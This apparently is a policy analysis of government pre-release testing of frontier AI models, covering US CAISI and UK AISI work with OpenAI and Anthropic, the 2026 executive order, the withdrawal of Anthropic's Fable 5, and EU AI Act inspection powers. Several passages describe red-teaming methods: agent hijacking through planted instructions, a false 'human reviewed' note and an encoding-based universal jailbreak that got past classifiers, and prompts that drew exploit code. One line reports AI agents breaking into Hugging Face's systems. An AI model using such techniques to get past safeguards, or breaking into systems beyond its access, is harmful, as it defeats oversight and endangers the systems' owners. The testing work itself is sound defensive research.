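In July 2025 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the system's design before it tested the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that the team found. Together, the flaws could let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on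 websites where the user had logged in.

The team first thought the flaws were useless because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions where the agent will read them, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Since May, AISI had also been working on OpenAI's safeguards against people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance. It let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led the company to fix product settings and retrain some classifiers.

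Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get around its models' safeguards. Anthropic gave testers the classifiers' scores in real time so they could refine an attack step by step. A false note saying that a human had already reviewed the material got it past early versions. Testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests, which hid the exchange in an encoding that the classifiers couldn't detect. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

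Neither company says it shared training data, training methods or a copy of the weights. Apart from the unreleased models, most of the material concerned defences, so even with access this deep, the companies gave up little secrecy about capabilities.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and could leave out any test that went badly for them. They also had a sympathetic inspector. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the president had asked CAISI to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". This sounds more like consulting than inspection, and it gives CAISI little reason to publish a finding that hurts a company. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* adds a second purpose for the work, helping governments understand the risks.

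### OpenAI's proposed bargain

On 13 March 2025, two months before AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company proposed a similar voluntary partnership with the federal government. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), made the proposal in response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The government would receive access and information "in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

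The offer addressed most of the worries a developer might have about inspection. The government would protect any information companies shared. It would create "glide paths" to federal contracts, including national security work, so inspection would bring market access. Participating companies would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, meaning that federal rules would displace them. A state legislature then could not turn what a company had volunteered to do into a stricter legal duty.

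How much relief OpenAI wanted is a little unclear. The figure of 781 counts all AI-related bills, but OpenAI specifically requested preemption only on frontier model security, with California's SB 1047 as the example, which is much narrower than the opening suggests.

The bigger problem was that the White House couldn't grant preemption on its own, because, as a footnote acknowledges, that would need an act of Congress. OpenAI was also offering something the government mostly had already, since the company had agreed to early access six months earlier without any public promise about state law.

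OpenAI could still threaten to stop the testing, but the more the company gains from it, the less reason officials have to believe the threat. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a year of government testing costs OpenAI $10m in staff time and delays, and saves it $30m in security work and avoided breaches. Stopping would leave the company $20m worse off, so officials could reasonably ignore the threat. OpenAI could bargain only with access whose costs to the company exceed the benefits, such as longer tests or a look at its training methods.

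In August 2025, OpenAI sought relief from state requirements directly from California, which did not require Congress to act. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to have California consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the letter's proposal, a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency would also count.

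Under the proposal, a developer would comply just by signing, whatever the testers later found and however little access it gave them. One of the two routes was an agreement that wasn't legally binding and whose terms weren't public. OpenAI already had such an agreement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, so it would have qualified immediately. The letter also asked California to spare small developers, so the proposal doesn't look like an attempt to burden start-ups. It could have disadvantaged only a large rival that had signed neither document.

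Lehane's argument about expertise was reasonable, because some tests need sensitive information and national security knowledge that a state doesn't have. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent also supports the point that government specialists can find what a company misses. But SB 53, the bill then before the legislature, was mainly about transparency, and a confidential test is a poor substitute for that. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal regulatory arbitrage, meaning that a company picks the easier of two sets of rules. The charge seems fair for the CAISI route but is weaker for the EU code, which helps companies comply with binding law.

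Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. OpenAI has since become more receptive to state regulation. In August 2026, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) describes the company's support for "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework. However, OpenAI still wants the federal government to lead the testing, through a stronger CAISI.

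### What Anthropic, Google and Meta asked for

Other developers answered the White House's request in March 2025, but OpenAI's submission was the most explicit about an exchange.

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements it had signed. The request was risky at the time. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described the institute as "being gutted" and noted that Anthropic presented AI risks in the language of national security to suit the new administration. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers like itself to test for them. In its testing proposals, Anthropic asked for nothing on state law in return.

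A developer that strongly feared precedent probably wouldn't ask for compulsory testing. A more cynical explanation for the request is that Anthropic already had a testing process, so a requirement would mostly inconvenience competitors without one, though the largest of them could easily afford one.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported both preemption of state laws on frontier models and voluntary federal evaluations, but did not make either conditional on the other. Its more original idea was "home government" testing, in which a developer's own government would test a model and other countries would accept the results instead of repeating the tests before letting it into their markets. This would address Nick Clegg's complaint about separate hurdles in every country. It would also have made it unclear whether AISI's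 tests of Gemini counted as home-government tests, because Google is American but DeepMind is in London.

Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or let competitors copy products. It also warned that disclosures could show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Companies rarely put the competitive reason for secrecy in writing, as Google did here.

Meta had less to trade because anyone, including officials, can download and test an open-weight model once it is released. The company could offer officials only access before release. Its main aim was to keep releasing open-weight models, and it opposed export controls on them. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* also reported Meta's warning that differing state rules would raise compliance costs.

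### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since August 2024. The total includes tests done both before and after release, and NIST doesn't break it down by developer, so it doesn't show how regularly any one company cooperated.

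The announcement describes the access in more detail than the 2024 one did. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments.

OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. If the wider group of evaluators was new, it would be a mild example of one agreement setting a precedent for wider inspection, because companies that had signed with a measurement agency would now be showing their models to other parts of the government. But the companies probably welcomed at least part of the expansion, since both had asked in March 2025 for some of what CAISI now described. OpenAI had proposed testing on the secure premises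 of federal agencies, and Anthropic had asked for classified computing for evaluations.

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed some 20 months after the first two developers, though that exaggerates the delay. Google was already sharing models with CAISI in 2025, as Hersey reported, so its agreement may have formalised an existing arrangement. Microsoft had relied heavily on OpenAI's models and had fewer of its own to submit, but xAI's delay is harder to explain.

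Doubts about the institute's survival may explain part of the wait. A company had little reason to negotiate with an agency that the new administration might close, and those doubts eased only in July 2025, when the Action Plan gave CAISI a continuing role. Reuters reporters Rozen and Soni described the new agreements as fulfilling a pledge from that month. That still leaves the nine months before the agreements to explain. In the last of those months, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Rozen and Soni wrote that its hacking abilities had alarmed American officials.

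The announcement also came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The reports can't have prompted the talks, because three agreements take more than a day to negotiate. But the companies may well have heard about the idea earlier, or the alarm over Mythos may have led to both the agreements and the pre-clearance plan.

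### Protection from regulation, or free expert testing?

OpenAI's own proposals are the best evidence that companies cooperated to protect themselves from heavier law. In March 2025 it offered to exchange access for relief from state law, and in August it asked California to accept a testing agreement as compliance. The timing also fits, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements in the context of that push for regulation. By May 2026, most of the leading American developers had joined, although CAISI did not name Meta among them. That is close to full participation, which seems to weaken the demand for law most.

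Fear of California's SB 1047 can't explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but Anthropic had concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both companies also kept their agreements after California enacted SB 53, when a company that had signed only to get relief from state law might have withdrawn.

The agreements didn't give companies much protection. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic had been giving models to another part of the government for a year and a half. Companies may still have signed for protection in 2024, but the designation should have made them less confident of getting it by 2026.

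The case that companies wanted free expert testing rests mainly on what the testers found and how much trouble the companies took to help them. Anthropic kept in daily contact with testers during critical phases, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI and met its staff about once a week. A company that wanted only political cover could have given testers the finished product for a few days. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, described the necessary national security expertise as "uniquely held" by institutions such as CAISI and AISI, in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If that is roughly right, developers couldn't buy the same help from a consultancy. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company will also develop shared datasets and methods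 with the government, which gives it a part in designing the tests.

Testing agreements may also have a marketing benefit, though this rests on two outsiders' guesses. When OpenAI first promised early access, Schwartz suggested in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that the company wouldn't want competitors to get a government stamp of approval first. Ronald Lewis, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, thought participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products.

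The companies' praise for the testers is somewhat weaker evidence of the testing's value because it was also politically useful. OpenAI published its account of the security work on 12 September 2025, a month after the letter to Newsom and while SB 53 was still undecided. xAI's long wait is also hard to explain if the testing was so valuable, unless xAI concluded from Mythos that the dangers were greater than it had thought.

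OpenAI and Anthropic probably did the work in 2025 more because the testing was useful to them than for political cover, which would have required far less access. OpenAI also sought relief from state law in return for cooperation that already benefited it. The timing of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI suggests that pressure from Washington mattered more for those companies, and in May 2026 they had no comparable public record of flaws found and fixed under the agreements. If the threat of compulsory review had faded, the amount of access they gave would have helped show their motives, but the White House issued an executive order on access to new models in June 2026.

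## American review before release since June 2026

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most capable models before other outsiders get them. Participation is formally voluntary, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two new models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI held back a launch at officials' request.

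### What the order asks of developers

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

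The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. They only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, through the commerce secretary. The NSA, an intelligence agency, may therefore learn a developer's secrets, although the order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property.

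A separate clause bars using the order to create any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order doesn't cite one. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer can't sue based on that clause alone.

The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases, and Just Security warns that a model could stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely.

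A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's memo *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell reported that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology executives (*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). By the time Trump signed, the industry had a much shorter review and a written promise that it was optional.

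### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of tests on Fable's safeguards by the US government, AISI and private organisations. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and received no objection.

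The trouble began when officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar report from Politico that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If officials asked only after the launch, that would explain why they hadn't objected before it.

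At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials don't have to publish a rule first, so the letter can stop a product very quickly. But its use against Anthropic was legally doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to all foreign nationals and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

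It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but never its weights or code, and the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The government's case is stronger for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive.

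Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models. But it repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

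By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable performed worse after its return.

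Anthropic made several commitments to the government as well:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
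- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The classifier may not have been what persuaded the government. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, blocking the technique on Fable did little to protect anyone. Anthropic's commitments may have mattered more. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved the partial return of Mythos 5, he wrote of "significant progress" and of the company's commitment to work on protocols and standards for security assessments. The official's original condition, time to strengthen government systems,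 may also have been partly met, but nobody has published evidence on that.

Much of what Anthropic offered built on nearly two years of testing with the government, and the company had been asking for mandatory tests since 2025. The computing power and the dedicated teams were a new expense. Anthropic also used the episode to shape future rules. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on such a scale, giving officials less reason to act.

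Anthropic's two announcements do not say how much revenue it lost. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days after only three days on sale. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove reports that a funding round in May had valued it at $965bn. A 1% fall in that valuation would have cost its owners almost $10bn, although there is no evidence that the withdrawal caused a fall.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the withdrawal risked discouraging foreign customers from depending on American AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that some allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Developers usually gain access to a foreign market by satisfying that country's government, but in this case the company's own government closed its foreign markets.

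### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy raised concerns. At the administration's request, OpenAI started with a small group of customers instead.

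*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback before giving them access. The restriction covered the flagship model, Sol, and its two cheaper versions. OpenAI's own safety policy would have let it release Sol, because its tests had put the model below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Sol had found possible starting points for attacks on Firefox and Chrome but hadn't produced a working attack.

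OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a review process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch bad news. The company presented its consent as the quickest route to a full release and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

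The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's wording reflects a worry about precedent. The company objected to officials influencing which customers could have the product and when. It didn't complain about the testing itself, and had been giving models to government testers since 2024. A company can accept inspection for its own benefit and still fear that officials will use the process to control releases.

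### How refusal became costly

The June order does not penalise developers that decline to take part. Developers still face pressure to do so because officials say they have other powers and are willing to use one of them against Anthropic.

The Commerce letter's weak legal basis gave companies less protection than it might seem, largely because the letter took effect at once, while a court case can take months or years. Even a company that expected to win would lose customers in the meantime. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented and reported that it worried both developers and their customers.

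Developers also could not be sure that a model was acceptable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. A developer could meet a published standard and launch with some confidence, but without one the safest course is to ask officials first and wait for their answer.

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that review is voluntary in law but in practice companies don't release a model until the government agrees. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model, and argues that OpenAI must have noticed it. This inference about OpenAI's motive is fairly safe, because OpenAI agreed to the limited launch exactly two weeks after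 Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

Anthropic, which refused, waited 19 days, and OpenAI, which consented, waited 13. Refusal was worse than this six-day gap suggests, because Anthropic had to switch off a product that people were already using, whereas OpenAI kept some customers throughout. Anthropic also couldn't know on 12 June that the controls would last less than three weeks, so a company deciding whether to refuse would have to allow for a much longer ban.

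Anthropic had allowed inspection but reportedly refused a request to pause or withdraw the model. No public case shows officials punishing a developer for declining to submit a model for testing. The June events are therefore stronger evidence that ignoring a request about a release harms a developer than that refusing a test does. In practice a developer may find it hard to separate the two, since officials who have just spent 30 days with a model are well placed to ask for a delay. Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic, and testing may even give officials more to worry about. But a developer that refused testing could still face the same letter, and fewer officials would understand its safeguards.

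The evidence for licensing after July is weaker. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, which it announced on 21 July, but that doesn't show it needed permission to launch. Anthropic's American-only release of Mythos 5.1 in September and the White House's reported request about British testers suggest that officials strongly influenced the models best at hacking, but don't show that every frontier release needed approval.

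By late June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the new vetting system had left some in the industry wanting a return to formal regulation like President Biden's. On his first day back in office, Trump had scrapped Biden's requirement that developers submit safety test results.

### The framework that the White House kept private

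The administration finished the framework on its own deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, it briefed companies at the White House and told them it would not publish the document. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all took part.

Accounts differ on whether smaller companies attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a variety of them did. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* cites a Semafor report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be true if officials included only a few smaller companies.

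Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to its sources, the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and they would rather see a model close to launch than an early version.

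During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, a review would delay the launch and also prevent the company from freely using its best model for its own work during that month. The rule would also limit the danger from unreleased models, which earlier proposals for regulation had often missed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, using models that included one OpenAI had not released.

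The sources could not tell Axios who would count as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one, a question that became important to Britain in September.

In the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials had already told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Along with later reports that CAISI staff answered to the White House, this suggests that control of testing was shifting there.

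When CAISI doesn't publish its findings, rivals learn less about a developer's model, and an embarrassing result may never come out. But a good result also helps the developer less. AISI's public tests independently supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April, whereas the public had only Anthropic's word that CAISI approved of Fable's safeguards in June.

Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor, but the White House still hadn't published it by early December. CBS News covered the lack of publication on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covered. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing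 to release information about it.

### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

According to Axios' sources, the framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Officials have not publicly explained why.

Law may be one reason the voluntary review leaves out open-weight models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. That would be a better reason to avoid compulsory rules than to limit a voluntary review. There is also the practical difficulty that a withdrawal like Fable's wouldn't work, because a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But this makes inspection before release more valuable,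 because it is the last point at which a warning could help.

Lobbying may have played a part. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. But Huang had plenty of other business to discuss with them, and the reports don't include what he asked for. The decision may not last, because officials told companies they might add open-weight models later, as *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported.

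Developers of open-weight models are not sure whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the delay and expense of a review, which could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model for review. The effect probably depends on the customer, since a hospital or a bank may care a good deal about federal review, while a start-up that wants a cheap model to modify probably won't.

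The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that most worry US officials, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American framework anyway.

### Do secret rules favour the largest companies?

In September, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers and leave open-source developers uninformed about the framework.

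A company that has read the framework can plan its tests, secure storage and launch date around it, while a competitor that hasn't has to guess. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. They would then miss any commercial benefit of official approval. Large companies can also afford staff in Washington who know the officials involved, which matters more when there are no written criteria.

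The choice of trusted partners could be just as important, because early access to the best model is a business advantage. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" argues that the leading companies may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from comprehensive regulation. It cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

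The review applies mainly to the leading developers, and most small ones escape it. This differs from the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described, in which a dominant firm supports a rule because it costs its rivals more than it costs the firm. The company most likely to be harmed is one that makes closed models and is just reaching the frontier, because it could face a review that its larger competitors had months to prepare for. An open-weight developer would be harmed only if customers came to see official review as a mark of quality.

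The leading companies' statements and actions don't suggest that they wanted this system. Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI objected to case-by-case access becoming permanent, and one of its executives had told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Public statements are weak evidence of what companies say in private meetings, and large developers could do well under a mandatory system too. Still, both companies had just seen how officials' discretion could delay their products. The secret framework may help incumbents against smaller rivals even if the incumbents would have preferred published rules.

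The main defence of secrecy is national security. If the government published its tests, attackers would learn what it checks and what it misses, and developers could train models to pass them. According to Mitchell, defenders also argued that the framework would keep changing with the technology. The Next Web considers the security argument the strongest available to the administration, though it found no official making it publicly.

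The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the tests than for the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Knowing who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company can challenge the result would help a smaller developer a lot and an attacker only a little. The administration could also have briefed every American developer under a confidentiality agreement, which would have addressed much of the complaint about competition without making anything public.

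Opponents have tried to force the document's release. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a Freedom of Information Act request, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its own request. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI publicly.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

By June, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk over the company's limits on military use. The day after the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that events kept proving his department was right to throw Anthropic out. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out the company since it resisted the Pentagon.

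The best evidence for this view is that competing models stayed on sale. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit, yet officials did not restrict it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if hacking ability justified the restriction, the administration should have restricted many other models too. Officials could answer that they feared what else a jailbroken Fable might do, since it shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, but nobody had found a jailbreak that gave broad access to those abilities.

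Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its best model, even though it had signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems and so had no comparable quarrel with them. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to show that Anthropic was not a special case.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
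| What they asked for | A pause or withdrawal | A limited first release |
| Company's reported response | Refused | Agreed |
| What officials did next | Required an export licence | Cleared a broad launch |
| Customers with access in the meantime | None | A small approved group |
| Wait for general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The companies' own choices could explain much of the difference in treatment. OpenAI agreed to a request before launching, so officials didn't need an export order. Anthropic had already launched and reportedly refused. A refusal by a company on good terms with the administration would help test this explanation, but there is no public example. OpenAI's consent isn't independent evidence of how officials treat a friendly company, because it came after they had made an example of Anthropic.

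Fable 5 returned quickly because the government lifted the controls within three weeks, in exchange for commitments that Anthropic was largely willing to make. This is also evidence against revenge as the main motive, since a government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the controls in place for longer, especially while the company was preparing to sell shares.

The administration was probably worried about hacking ability in general, since it restricted both companies' models within a month. But the dispute with the Pentagon may have made officials quicker to use force and less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation that the jailbreak was minor. Transformer concluded at the time that it was hard to tell safety concerns from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked, and the letter did little to settle the question because it gave no details of the security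 concern. If the dispute was decisive, another developer on good terms with Washington could refuse a request at much less risk than Anthropic did.

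## The European Union's code of practice and its requests to test cyber models

The EU AI Act lets officials examine general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, and fine companies that refuse. Officials have had these powers only since 2 August 2026. That spring, they could only ask to see the new models that were best at hacking, though everyone involved knew that officials could soon require it.

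### What the AI Act lets officials do

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread on a large scale. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four extra duties for a company that provides such a model. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

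The power to inspect comes from Articles 91 to 93. Article 55 imposes four duties on the company, which could fulfil them all without giving officials access to the model. Some press accounts, such as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, mistakenly attribute the power to inspect to Article 55.

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to send inputs to a model) or through other means, including source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict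 the model's availability or withdraw it.

The EU can fine a company just for failing to provide the requested access. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30bn could be fined up to €900m. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may raise or lower it.

The Commission did not specify how much inspectors could access until 20 July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of inspectors' activity. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them, but also makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse of an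 inspector's account.

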